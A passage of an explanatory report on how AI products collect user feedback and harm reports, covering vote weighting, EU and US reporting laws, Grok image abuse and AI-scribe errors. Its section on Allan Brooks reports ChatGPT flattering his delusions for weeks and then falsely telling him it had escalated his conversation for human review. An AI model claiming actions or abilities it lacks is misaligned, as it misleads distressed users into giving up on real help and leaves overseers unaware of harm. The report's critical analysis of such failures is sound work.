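| Dislike | 12% | 30% for recommended videos, 45% for watched videos |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |

The 39% is higher than the rate at which YouTube users saw unwanted videos, because Mozilla deliberately had its assistants look at many pairs that were likely to be similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that the rate for the control group across all recommendations was about 2.3%. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because Mozilla assigned people at random. Mozilla was also campaigning for better controls, and asked readers of its results to sign a petition to YouTube.

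YouTube replied that Mozilla expected the buttons to do something they were not designed for. A spokesperson quoted in Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* said that users could block a video or channel, but that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This reasonably answers part of the complaint, since someone who dislikes one bad cooking video may still want others. It is a weaker defence of the button for blocking a channel, because Mozilla found that videos from blocked channels still sometimes appeared, though about a quarter as often as in the control group.

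Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found a much larger effect for "not interested". They ran 139 simulated users on YouTube in August 2022. Each watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics and then tried one method of removing that topic, up to 40 times. In Mozilla's study, real people rejected a video and then kept using YouTube as they liked, which may have brought the topic back. The two studies' percentages therefore measure different things, and together they suggest that the button works for someone who uses it persistently. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a video. The researchers also surveyed Americans, 44% of whom did not know that "not interested" existed.

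A more recent audit of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), also found that "Not Interested" made a topic appear less often in test accounts. In a few accounts, the topic returned once they resumed watching videos about it.

People seemed to vote more when the button was easier to use. Those who saw Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was not statistically significant because a few people voted so often, but it became significant when Mozilla excluded the heaviest voters. But more votes would not have helped much if each one had so little effect.

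YouTube's users wanted their votes to change their own recommendations. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT could help change the model for all of its users, then about 500 million a week, most of whom had not voted on that kind of answer. Giving votes the weight that suits one person's video feed may therefore be much too high for a shared model, especially one that people ask for medical advice.

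### Keeping votes and warnings apart

Even so, there is a good case for training on votes. Users try a product in situations that no test team would think of, and at a scale that no company could afford to pay for. Frik and colleagues argue that users' feedback may also be more representative than trained raters' feedback. OpenAI still considers votes useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company that ignored votes would have to rely more on its own staff's idea of a good answer.

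If a company adds all thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into one score, safety warnings can almost disappear. Suppose 1,000 people rate answers of a certain kind, and 970 click thumbs-up. The other 30 click thumbs-down because the chatbot told them to stop taking a prescribed drug. An approval rate of 97% is excellent as a measure of preference, but 30 such warnings are alarming, because other users' approval doesn't make the advice safer.

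It would be safer to treat votes as preferences, give them limited weight, and handle harm reports separately. A reviewer could read the 30 warnings and turn them into a test that every new model must pass, however popular it is. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) points out that video services already usually separate flagging a video as unwanted from reporting it as harmful. It also found that people sometimes watched a video for a long time and still flagged it as unwanted, so watch time can be a poor guide to what people want.

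Users don't always choose the right control, as the eBay interviews showed, so the company has to sort some of the feedback itself. If someone clicks thumbs-down and then picks a preset for harm, the software can send the report to a reviewer as well as count the vote.

Separate handling doesn't help people who don't know they have been misled, because they don't report anything. A company needs its own tests to catch these cases, such as the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked. It could also ask users again later, since the low approval among Claude users who expressed regret suggests that people can judge advice better once they have seen the results. Sharma, McCain and colleagues propose periodic check-ins and training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. Later answers would be slower and more expensive to collect than thumbs ratings, and some of the people with the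 most to regret may never come back to give them.

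## A chatbot that falsely said it had alerted its maker: Allan Brooks's report

Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, tried to report what had gone wrong with ChatGPT, first through the chat itself and then through OpenAI's support desk. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the conversations with Brooks's permission and published an analysis in October 2025.

According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, the trouble began in May 2025, when he asked ChatGPT to explain pi. He spent more than 300 hours talking to it over about three weeks. ChatGPT told him that he had found a revolutionary kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments, and that he should warn people. He contacted the US National Security Agency and Canada's federal police, among others. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times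 whether any of this was real, and it reassured him each time. He finally asked Google's Gemini, which put the chances that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". These are one side's allegations, but the complaint's quotations about reporting match Adler's. All of this happened after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic April update.

### A report made in the chat

Once Brooks understood what had happened, he told ChatGPT, "This needs to be reported to open ai immediately." ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation, which it said "will be logged, reviewed, and taken seriously". When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT replied that his distressed language automatically triggered a moderation flag and that ChatGPT had also triggered one manually.

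A few hours later he asked for the status of the report. ChatGPT told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". The same answer, as quoted in the complaint, classified the incident under headings such as psychological harm and unsafe real-world instruction, and said the next step was a manual review by OpenAI's safety and moderation teams.

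OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT had no way to trigger a human review. ChatGPT also had no access to the flags that OpenAI's automatic systems put on conversations. Those systems may have flagged Brooks's conversation, but ChatGPT had no basis for telling him so.

A chatbot can file a report only if the model can call software that writes a record where reviewers will find it. ChatGPT had no such software to call, so its answer was only text. A model trained on human writing can easily produce what a helpful support agent would write, including severity levels and next steps. Brooks's request for proof couldn't expose the problem because the model answered it with more text.

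### Why Brooks had reason to believe it

It is natural to expect the chat to take a report, as some participants in the eBay interviews did. Everything the reviewer needs is already in the conversation, and the user can explain the problem in their own words instead of choosing a preset option. Many companies' customer service starts with a chatbot, and some of these chatbots can open a case. ChatGPT had already helped Brooks draft his warnings to the authorities, so asking it to message its maker must have seemed a small request.

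Even a former OpenAI employee was unsure whether to believe ChatGPT. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes Adler as saying that he had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT didn't really have this ability. He still found its claims "so convincing and so adamant" that he wondered whether the company had added it. He was able to email his former employer to check, which ordinary users can't do.

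A false receipt for a report is worse than none because it gives the user a reason to stop trying. If ChatGPT had told Brooks that it couldn't report anything, he could have gone straight to the support desk. He was suspicious enough to keep checking, but many people wouldn't be. If a chatbot told the nurse that it had reported its own electrode advice, she would probably go back to her patient, and nobody would warn the other theatre staff.

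Falsely claiming to have alerted the company does further harm when the user is in distress. Brooks had just learned that ChatGPT had spent weeks telling him things that weren't true, and it answered his complaint with another falsehood. Someone who believes that a safety team is reviewing their case may also put off looking for help elsewhere. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. Like Brooks, he was relying on a channel that didn't exist, because he believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Nothing suggests that a working channel would have saved him.

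### The emails to support

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support desk to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He described its severe psychological effect on him, offered the full transcripts, and said he feared that others might be harmed before they got away. Among other specifics, he wrote that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

After some back-and-forth with an automated screening message, Brooks got a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked whether anyone had read his email, wrote that this was "a serious report of psychological harm", and asked OpenAI to pass it to its Trust & Safety or legal team. The next reply was a general explanation of why chatbots make things up, with advice to click thumbs-down on any response that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic".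 He wrote again and attached files of excerpts, but OpenAI still didn't engage with the details.

Brooks's messages did reach the support desk, unlike the alerts the chatbot falsely claimed to have sent. They were mishandled at triage, where a person or software seems to have treated his report of harm first as a question about personalisation settings and then as a complaint about accuracy, even though he had named the teams that should see it.

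The advice to use the thumbs-down was especially unsuitable because a vote rates one answer, and Brooks was reporting a pattern across weeks of conversation that no single message shows well. He had also written a detailed account, and the thumbs-down is designed for people who don't want to write one.

According to the complaint, it took several emails to get a reply from a person, who acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Someone at OpenAI had therefore understood the report, but several emails in, Adler saw no sign that it had reached anyone able to change ChatGPT.

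OpenAI also had software that could have detected the problem without Brooks's help. Adler ran the company's safety classifiers, programs that label text, on one long conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. They flagged 83% of those messages for over-validating Brooks. This suggests that a support agent with access to the classifiers could have checked his story in minutes, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was running them on his chats at the time.

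### Other people who complained to support

A small set of interviews gives some idea of how people other than Brooks fared. In November 2025, Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adults who had long-running relationships with AI companions, meaning chatbots used for friendship, romance or emotional support (*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, 2026). Participants had used specialised apps such as Replika and Nomi.AI, as well as general chatbots, for between four months and five years.

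A few of them had tried to report something harmful. One got what they called a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested they had probably tried to bypass the app's safety rules. Another left Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with people who raised genuine problems on its Discord server. A third described a lead developer telling users they must have prompted the behaviour themselves, and said technical faults had kept them from posting in the reporting channels. A fourth had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and heard nothing for more than a month.

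In several of these accounts the company blamed the user, which it hadn't done to Brooks. The user may be responsible, since what a companion writes depends heavily on what its user has typed. But a moderator can only find out by reading the conversation, and one who starts by accusing the user is unlikely to be shown it.

Eom and colleagues recruited only from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions. They point out that this probably overrepresents engaged, positive users and misses people who gave up or suffered severe harm. They also didn't set out to check participants' accounts with the companies. The interviews therefore show some ways a support channel can fail, but not how often it does.

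They also show why a private channel matters. One participant posted a screenshot of a conversation with her companion and received death and rape threats. People who posted ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 may be less willing to share a conversation that makes them look lonely or ill.

### What OpenAI has changed

When Nolan asked OpenAI about Adler's findings, a spokesperson replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. The spokesperson said the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks in long sessions. This reply is more about the weeks before Brooks's report than about the report itself.

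OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several similar changes. In October 2025 the company updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better, and extended its rules on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model named in Brooks's lawsuit, from ChatGPT.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, deals more directly with ChatGPT's false claim that it had alerted OpenAI. Under these rules, a model must by default not mislead users, and should be forthright about its "capabilities, and actions", especially where a reasonable user might find them surprising or consequential. ChatGPT's answers to Brooks met neither requirement, since they claimed an ability it lacked and an action it hadn't taken.

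One example in OpenAI's rules resembles Brooks's case. A user is frightened because someone is hanging around outside their home, and the model replies, "I'm contacting the police for you right now." OpenAI marks this reply as a violation for "Overstepping", which means the model does too much. But if the model has no way to call the police, the greater danger is that the user will stop trying to call them.

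In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to the rules titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The title at least fits the problem, and it matches Adler's advice that a developer should write honesty about the product's abilities into its principles. But the section will help only if it changes what the model does. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the rules a "north star" that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to, and present tests of how well its models follow them. A useful test for this case would have a distressed user ask the model to report itself, doubt the answer, and ask for the status hours later.

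### Saying no and pointing to the form

The easiest remedy is for the chatbot to say what it can't do. ChatGPT could have told Brooks that it couldn't contact OpenAI's staff or see whether anyone was reviewing the conversation, and then linked to the report form. Adler suggests making such answers reliable by giving the model an up-to-date list of the product's features. An instruction to be honest isn't enough without accurate information, because the same model can run in products with different functions, and its training can't cover features the company adds later.

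This leaves the user with more work. Brooks would have had to leave the conversation, find the relevant parts of a transcript of more than a million words, and describe what happened again in a form. The model might also start making false promises again, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats. To prevent that, the harness could recognise a request to report and display a fixed link itself. It would sometimes show the link to someone who only wanted help complaining about an airline, but that is a minor nuisance.

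A link is also useful only if the staff who receive the reports handle them well. If it leads to the same replies that Brooks got by email, it won't help him, even if the chatbot has accurately described what it can do.

### A reporting function with a real receipt

OpenAI could instead give ChatGPT the reporting function it claimed to have. When a user asked to report a conversation, the model would call the function, and the software running the model would show the user a draft containing their own words and the messages they wanted to include. Once the user confirmed, the software would save the report and display a case number, or an error if the save failed. If the user later asked about the report's status, the answer would come from the report database.

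The software should write the receipt and show it outside the chat text, perhaps in a panel that the model can't imitate. Otherwise a user couldn't tell a real case number from an invented one. The product also needs a report button that works without the model, because a model that has misled someone for weeks may misunderstand the request or talk them out of reporting.

Easier reporting would bring more false alarms. People would report conversations as a joke, during role-play, or because the chatbot had refused them something. Asking the user to confirm would prevent some of these, as would barring the model from filing reports on its own initiative. Reports that the user didn't ask for could also do harm. The participant who complained about OpenAI in the companion interviews said ChatGPT had switched to a safety response, with a visible badge, after they expressed a feeling. They "felt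 stigmatized" and said it was like a punishment.

Privacy is harder to solve, because three weeks of intimate conversation may cover a person's health, family and work, and someone who asks for a report may not mean to share all of it with a reviewer. But a short excerpt could leave out the gradual build-up that Brooks wanted OpenAI to see. A sensible default would be to send the messages the user has selected and let the reviewer ask for more.

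Even a genuine receipt can mislead, because people will tend to assume that somebody is reading their report when the case number only shows that it is stored in a database. The company should therefore include in the receipt only what has happened so far, and mention human review only if it has the staff to do it.

### A separate route for psychological harm

Both remedies need a recipient who can recognise a report like Brooks's. Adler accepts that many support staff aren't equipped to deal with users in crisis, and that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions. In a separate route, software or a first reader would pick out possible reports of harm and pass them to a small trained team, which could read transcripts and directly contact the people who work on the model.

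As an example with invented numbers, suppose a support desk gets 100,000 messages a day, of which 20 report serious psychological harm. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would pass on 18 real reports and about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 50 of the messages reaching the team would be real reports. But at five minutes each, reading them all would take about 85 hours, or roughly 11 people working an eight-hour day, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can afford.

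The filter would still miss two real reports a day, and some customers would learn to write "psychological harm" to get past the automated replies. A question on the contact form, such as whether a conversation has hurt the user or someone else, would reduce the number of missed reports but probably lead more customers to get past the automated replies this way. The team would also spend its days reading disturbing and very private material, so its members would need support.

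Some users would treat the reporting route as a crisis service, which it can't be if the first reply takes a day. The automatic acknowledgement should straight away give crisis contacts for the user's country and say when a person will read the report.

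## Report forms required by law for illegal content

OpenAI could decide how to handle Allan Brooks's emails. For some kinds of illegal content, laws in Europe and the United States require companies to deal with users' reports. A report that includes the right details counts as a notice, and the company has to decide what to do about the content. Telling a nurse to put an electrode in the wrong place is dangerous but probably not illegal, so she would still depend on the company's own form.

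The person reporting may also never have used the product. The nurse and Brooks were both using the chatbot they wanted to report, but a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered with AI may have no thumbs-down button to click.

### What Article 16 requires

Article 16 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires every hosting service, however small, to give people an electronic way to report content they consider illegal. Hosting services store information for their users, and include social networks, web hosts and online marketplaces. Anyone can report content, with or without an account. The rule has applied to providers generally since 17 February 2024. "Illegal" means contrary to EU law or the law of a member state, so what counts as illegal can differ between countries.

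The host must make it easy to submit a notice with an explanation of why the content is illegal and its exact location, usually a web address. The notice also includes the sender's name and email address, and a statement that they honestly believe it is accurate and complete. People reporting child sexual abuse material don't have to identify themselves.

If the notice includes contact details, the host must promptly confirm receipt. It must then decide on the notice, tell the sender the outcome and how to challenge it, and disclose any use of automated tools. The Act requires hosts to handle notices in a timely, diligent and objective way, but sets no deadline in hours or days. A host that invented a receipt or a review, as ChatGPT did for Brooks, would break the law.

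The explanation in a notice can affect the host's liability under European law. A host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. The host then risks liability if it leaves the content up. A vague notice has much less force, because the host can reasonably say it couldn't tell what was wrong.

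A host that removes or restricts a post must tell the person who posted it why, including which law or rule it relied on. The sender of the notice is entitled only to the decision. Online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread content to the public, must run an internal complaints system where either side can contest the outcome, though small companies are exempt.

Platforms can also take measures against people who misuse notices, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024). The Act requires a platform to warn anyone who frequently sends obviously unfounded notices, and then to stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. This would deter one person who keeps filing false reports, but it might not deter an organised campaign like Operation Smackdown, in which many people could each send a few.

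### Which AI services the rule covers

Article 16 clearly covers AI-generated content that someone posts on a hosting service, such as a fake nude on Instagram or a defamatory chatbot answer pasted into a forum. It applies no matter which tool made the content.

It is less clear whether the rule covers the tool itself. The Act doesn't mention chatbots or image generators by name. It defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided, at that user's request. A user provides the prompt, but the model writes the answer, so a chatbot company could argue that the answer is its own content and that it isn't hosting anything. But the company usually saves the conversation so the user can return to it, and the user shaped its contents.

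The argument for coverage is stronger when the product lets users publish. If someone shares a conversation through a public link or puts a generated picture in the product's gallery, the company stores and displays it because the user asked it to. When Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts an image publicly on the social network X, X hosts the post. The argument is weakest for private conversations. Private images are also hard to report in practice, because the person depicted usually doesn't know the image exists and has no web address to put in a notice.

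Some chatbots also search the web. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) counts search engines among the services that Article 16 concerns. If that is right, a chatbot's search function might need a notice form even if its ordinary conversations don't. Some AI companies already offer a form for illegal content, so in practice whether Article 16 applies may matter more for the reply than for the form. Where it doesn't apply, the company can collect the report without having to give anyone a decision.

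### Facebook's and Instagram's forms

A platform can provide a report form that is very hard to use. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, put unnecessary steps and extra demands in the way of people reporting illegal content. It also said both services appeared to use "dark patterns", designs that confuse people or discourage them from continuing. Meta denied that it had broken the law and said it had already changed its reporting tools to comply.

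The dispute ended on 30 November 2026, when the Commission accepted promises from Meta. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026), users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool, which Meta promised to cut to two. Meta will fill in the web address and name for people who are signed in, and let them choose a common category such as fraud or illegal goods instead of writing a legal explanation. It will also remove what the Commission called emotionally manipulative language, such as prompts urging people to consult a lawyer before reporting.

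Cutting the number of clicks could help many more people finish a report. If 5% of people gave up at each click, for example, 90% would remain after two clicks, 57% after 11 and 36% after 20. The people who give up aren't necessarily those with the weakest complaints. Someone who has just found a sexual image of herself may have less patience for a long form than a company lawyer who files copyright complaints every day.

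Meta also promised to separate reports of illegal content from reports of posts that break its own rules. This differs from the overlapping paths that Frik and colleagues recommended. The Commission's approach has a legal advantage, since Meta can tell which reports are notices that entitle the sender to a decision. But someone who reports a threat under Meta's rules, without realising that it is also a crime, may lose that right. Meta could reduce the risk by asking everyone the same simple question about what happened and working out the legal status itself.

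The promises are legally binding and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The deadline is therefore the end of March 2027, more than three years after the rule began to apply. The Commission settled this part of the case without a final decision that the old forms were illegal, so other companies have a detailed example to follow but no ruling.

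Three days later, the Commission announced another preliminary finding against Meta, this time over scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists inadequate reporting tools among several alleged failures. Some of the scams used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. The Commission wants Meta to let users easily report large numbers of suspected scam ads. Even with a two-click form, reporting 200 copies of the same fake is slow. Meta can still contest the finding, but if the final decision goes against it, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

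### An experiment with AI help

People who use Facebook's German form to report illegal content currently have to choose which law it breaks. The form, which Sekwenz and colleagues reproduce, lists 22 options that name provisions of German law, such as treasonous forgery and forming a terrorist organisation abroad, followed by "Something else". Most people don't know how these offences differ.

The researchers, most of whom work at Delft University of Technology, tested whether an AI assistant could help. They built a mock social network with a reporting form modelled on Facebook's and recruited people living in Germany through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. After exclusions, 450 participants remained. Each person looked through a feed of ten harmless posts and two that were illegal under German law. The two illegal posts were versions of the same offence, which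 was either displaying banned symbols, publicly inciting crime, inciting hatred or selling drugs.

Participants who reported a post had to choose a legal category, mark which elements of the offence were present, and point to evidence in the text. They also chose what the platform should do and judged whether that was proportionate. They earned a bonus for correct categories and good explanations. The researchers randomly put 150 people in each of three groups:

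- The first group had no help.
- The second saw one suggested category, already highlighted, with a short reason.
- The third saw arguments for and against several categories, with none selected.

Each person with an assistant received, by design, a correct suggestion for one illegal post and a wrong one for the other. The wrong suggestions were nearly right, related but too broad, or irrelevant.

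One post read, "They won't listen unless we burn down their offices tomorrow. Who's in?" The correct category is public incitement to crime, because the writer calls on others to commit arson. Breach of the peace by threatening to commit offences is close but incorrect, since the post also sounds like a threat.

A participant with no help has to find both categories in the list and work out how they differ. In the second group, an assistant that picks the wrong category might highlight breach of the peace and explain that the writer is threatening to burn down offices. The explanation is convincing because the post does make that threat. If the participant accepts it, she may never consider what "Who's in?" adds.

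In the third group, she might read that the post contains a threat, which supports breach of the peace, and that it invites other people to join in, which supports incitement. The researchers gave the wrong category stronger arguments when the assistant was meant to be wrong, but she still had to choose between the categories. The two kinds of help had these results:

| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
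|---|---|---|
| Correct category when the assistant was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct category when the assistant was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the assistant was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

When the assistant was wrong, more than half of the people who saw a single suggestion chose the wrong category. Near misses misled people most. Irrelevant suggestions misled them least, presumably because people could see that the suggestions made no sense, and the arguments helped less when the suggestions were irrelevant. When the assistant was right, the small difference in accuracy could have been due to chance. The 32-second difference in speed was borderline significant, and the researchers did not compare speed when the assistant was wrong.

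These figures give a rough idea of when each design is better. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, the expected accuracy is:

One suggestion: 0.867*p* + 0.46(1 − *p*)

Arguments: 0.82*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.86. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, accuracy would be 74% with one suggestion and 80% with arguments. If it is right 95% of the time, accuracy would be 85% with one suggestion and 82% with arguments. The break-even point is uncertain because it depends on the small difference that may be due to chance. People might also trust an assistant more and check it less as they learn that it is usually right.

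Neither kind of help made people's explanations better. Two trained coders scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on four aspects of quality, including how many elements of the offence it covered and how deep its reasoning was. The three groups' average scores differed by less than 0.2 points on every aspect, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Explanations were also about as good when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. The scores don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a single suggestion can make explanations worse than no help, since the group with no help scored slightly lower.

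This result is disappointing for notices because Article 16 calls for an explanation but doesn't require the sender to name a statute. The researchers think their form may already have helped everyone because it included a question about each element of the offence. They suggest that a better assistant would point out what is missing from an explanation without writing the legal argument.

A more serious gap is that the experiment compared accuracy only between the two groups with an assistant, so it doesn't show whether either kind of help is better than none. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, which makes the study a poor guide to how often people send mistaken notices. They used only four kinds of offence, all in fairly short, clearly illegal posts.

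Much of the difficulty comes from the list of offences, which a platform can remove from the form. If the form instead asked, "Is someone encouraging other people to commit a crime?", most people could answer for the arson post without an assistant. The platform's staff or software could then find the right section of the criminal code. Meta's promise to offer common categories is a step in this direction.

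### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act is much narrower in the content it covers but sets a firm deadline. It applies to intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI fakes. It became law in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours after receiving a valid request to remove the image and any known identical copies, according to the *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the law.

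The duty covers social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming platforms that mainly provide a forum for users' content. It also covers services that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. Here too, it is uncertain whether AI products are covered, because a chatbot used only in private doesn't obviously provide a forum.

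A valid request needs a physical or electronic signature and enough information for the platform to find the image, according to National Law Review. The person must also give contact details and state their good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. Someone else can send the request on their behalf, but a stranger who comes across the image can't. In Europe, that stranger could send an Article 16 notice.

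| | EU notice | US removal request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | Anyone | The person shown, or someone acting for them |
| What it covers | Any illegal content | Intimate images published without consent |
| Deadline | No fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
| What the sender gets | A receipt and a decision | Removal, if the request is valid |
| What the person who posted it gets | Reasons and a way to object | No right to reasons or an appeal under the Act |
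| Repeated false reports | Platforms must suspend the sender after a warning | No similar rule |

The Act doesn't require a receipt, but the FTC's chairman has advised platforms to give every request an identifying number. The sender, the platform and the FTC could then be sure they were discussing the same image. A sender who has waited 48 hours could also take the number to the FTC.

The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to the agency's complaint website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, if a platform hasn't removed the image or responded in time. A platform that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

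So far, the FTC appears to have relied on warnings rather than lawsuits. It wrote to major platforms on 11 May 2026, before the duty began, and Newsroom America reported on 20 May that it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The letters don't show how many platforms meet the deadline. That would require figures on how many requests platforms receive and how quickly they deal with them. Complaints to the FTC are an incomplete measure because they come only from people who know its complaint website exists.

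### False requests

Before Congress passed the Act, digital rights groups objected that people would use it to remove lawful speech. Someone could falsely claim to be the person in a legal pornographic video, or report an embarrassing news photograph as intimate. The platform has two days to judge the claim, often without knowing who is shown or what they agreed to.

The law's incentives make this worse. According to Mondaq, platforms are protected from liability if they remove an image in good faith that turns out not to qualify. If a platform thinks a request has only a 2% chance of being valid, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of up to about $1,060 (2% of $53,088), while one ordinary post is worth almost nothing to the platform. The real expected penalty is much smaller because the FTC won't pursue every case, but removing the image without looking closely is still the cheapest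 policy.

Supporters can reply that delay does far more harm here than in most other cases. An intimate image can spread to thousands of people in two days, and restoring a wrongly removed post is easier than recovering every copy of a real intimate image. Requiring a signature and contact details also discourages some false requests. These are good reasons to remove the image first, but weaker reasons to deny the person who posted it a chance to object afterwards. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and add a right of appeal and a penalty for people who repeatedly lie. The European rules already provide for an appeal and for the suspension of repeat offenders.

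### Grok and the next image

Even a perfect removal system deals only with images that already exist. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to alter photographs of others without their consent. Techdirt, a technology policy site, describes how Grok put people, including some children, into bikinis or otherwise undressed them. Much of this happened in public on X. Musk at first joined in. He asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and replied "perfect". He later said that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences".

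If a woman in Europe finds one of these pictures of herself on X, she can send a notice that gives the post's address and explains why the post is illegal. In the United States, she can send a removal request only if the picture counts as intimate. The Act's definition depends on nudity or sexual conduct, so a humiliating picture that puts her in a bikini may not qualify.

If she succeeds, X removes the picture, but the person who made it can upload her photograph again and ask for another. Software can block exact copies of removed images by hashing, which means turning each image file into a short code and comparing it with the codes of the removed images. The FTC recommends hashing, according to National Law Review. But a newly generated picture has a different code, even if it comes from the same photograph and the same request. More tolerant hashing can match a cropped or resized copy,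 but it may not match a picture of her in a different pose.

A generator that makes one such picture of her a minute would make 2,880 in the 48 hours a platform has to remove the first. A request must give the location of each one, so she has to keep looking for pictures of herself.

To stop the next picture, the company must change the generator. It can train the model to refuse, check requests before the model acts on them, or scan finished pictures before showing them. In January 2026, after the public outcry, X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. Such a block protects people who don't know that anyone has targeted them, which no report form can do. But a filter strict enough to catch every harmful edit will sometimes block legitimate ones, such as a swimwear shop's edits to a photograph of its own model.

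xAI was in an unusually good position to connect the two remedies, because it had bought X in 2025. Staff who received a complaint about a Grok picture could have traced the request that produced it and used it to test whether the next version would refuse. When someone makes a picture with one company's app and posts it on another's platform, the platform can remove it but can't change the app. It would have to pass the report on, and neither Article 16 nor the removal rule in the Take It Down Act requires it to do so.

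The European Act has a separate rule that can apply to a whole system. As Sekwenz and colleagues explain, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risk that their services spread illegal content. Regulators can therefore ask what a platform has done about its built-in generator. A thousand notices about similar pictures would be good evidence that the platform hasn't done enough, but the woman who sends one of them has no right under Article 16 to demand a change to Grok.

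The FTC has tried using the removal rule against services built to make these images. Its warning letter to "nudify" services, which use AI to undress people in photographs, treats them as platforms that must have a removal process. This gives the FTC a way to penalise services that ignore victims, but a service could satisfy that rule by deleting each picture on request while continuing to make new ones.

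Minnesota has gone further with a law against the nudification technology itself, and xAI has sued to block the law. Masnick, writing in Techdirt, condemns these apps but argues that the law is so broad that it probably violates the constitutional right to free speech. A narrower ban might survive, but lawmakers would have to describe the forbidden pictures precisely enough to avoid banning lawful art, satire and medical images. This is harder than moderating a finished picture in its context, because a rule for a generator has to work for requests that nobody has made yet.

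Police have arrested several people accused of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X, according to Techdirt. In July 2026 xAI sued a user over such images while facing lawsuits from people who say the company should be liable. Punishment may deter some users, but it depends on identifying them, and someone whose picture appears on an anonymous account often can't find out who runs it without the platform's help.

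## Adding up reports: clinicians, an AI scribe and public channels

People use a legal notice to ask a company to decide about one picture or post. Other faults show up only when someone compares many reports. For example, if 30 doctors find wrong doses in AI-written notes about the same kind of prescription, the software probably has a fault that its maker could fix.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for patterns of this kind at a large US hospital system. An AI scribe is software that drafts the doctor's note from the conversation in a medical visit.

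### What the doctors reported

The hospital system offered scribes to any outpatient doctor who wanted one. The main data came from a scribe called Abridge and covered June 2024 to October 2025. In the app, doctors could type a comment about a particular note. The 470 doctors in the data used Abridge for 50,123 visits and left 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 visits. Of these doctors, 415 left none, and one wrote 151, almost a third of the total.

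The researchers used software that turns each comment into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and then groups comments whose numbers are close. Some of the first groups had nothing to do with safety, including one of 22 comments praising the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome". The researchers removed 77 comments and grouped the other 390 again.

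| Subject of the comments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medication names, doses and instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, names and pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
| Errors and gaps in the patient's history or the treatment plan | 60 | 15.4% |
| Missing discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or symptoms credited to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
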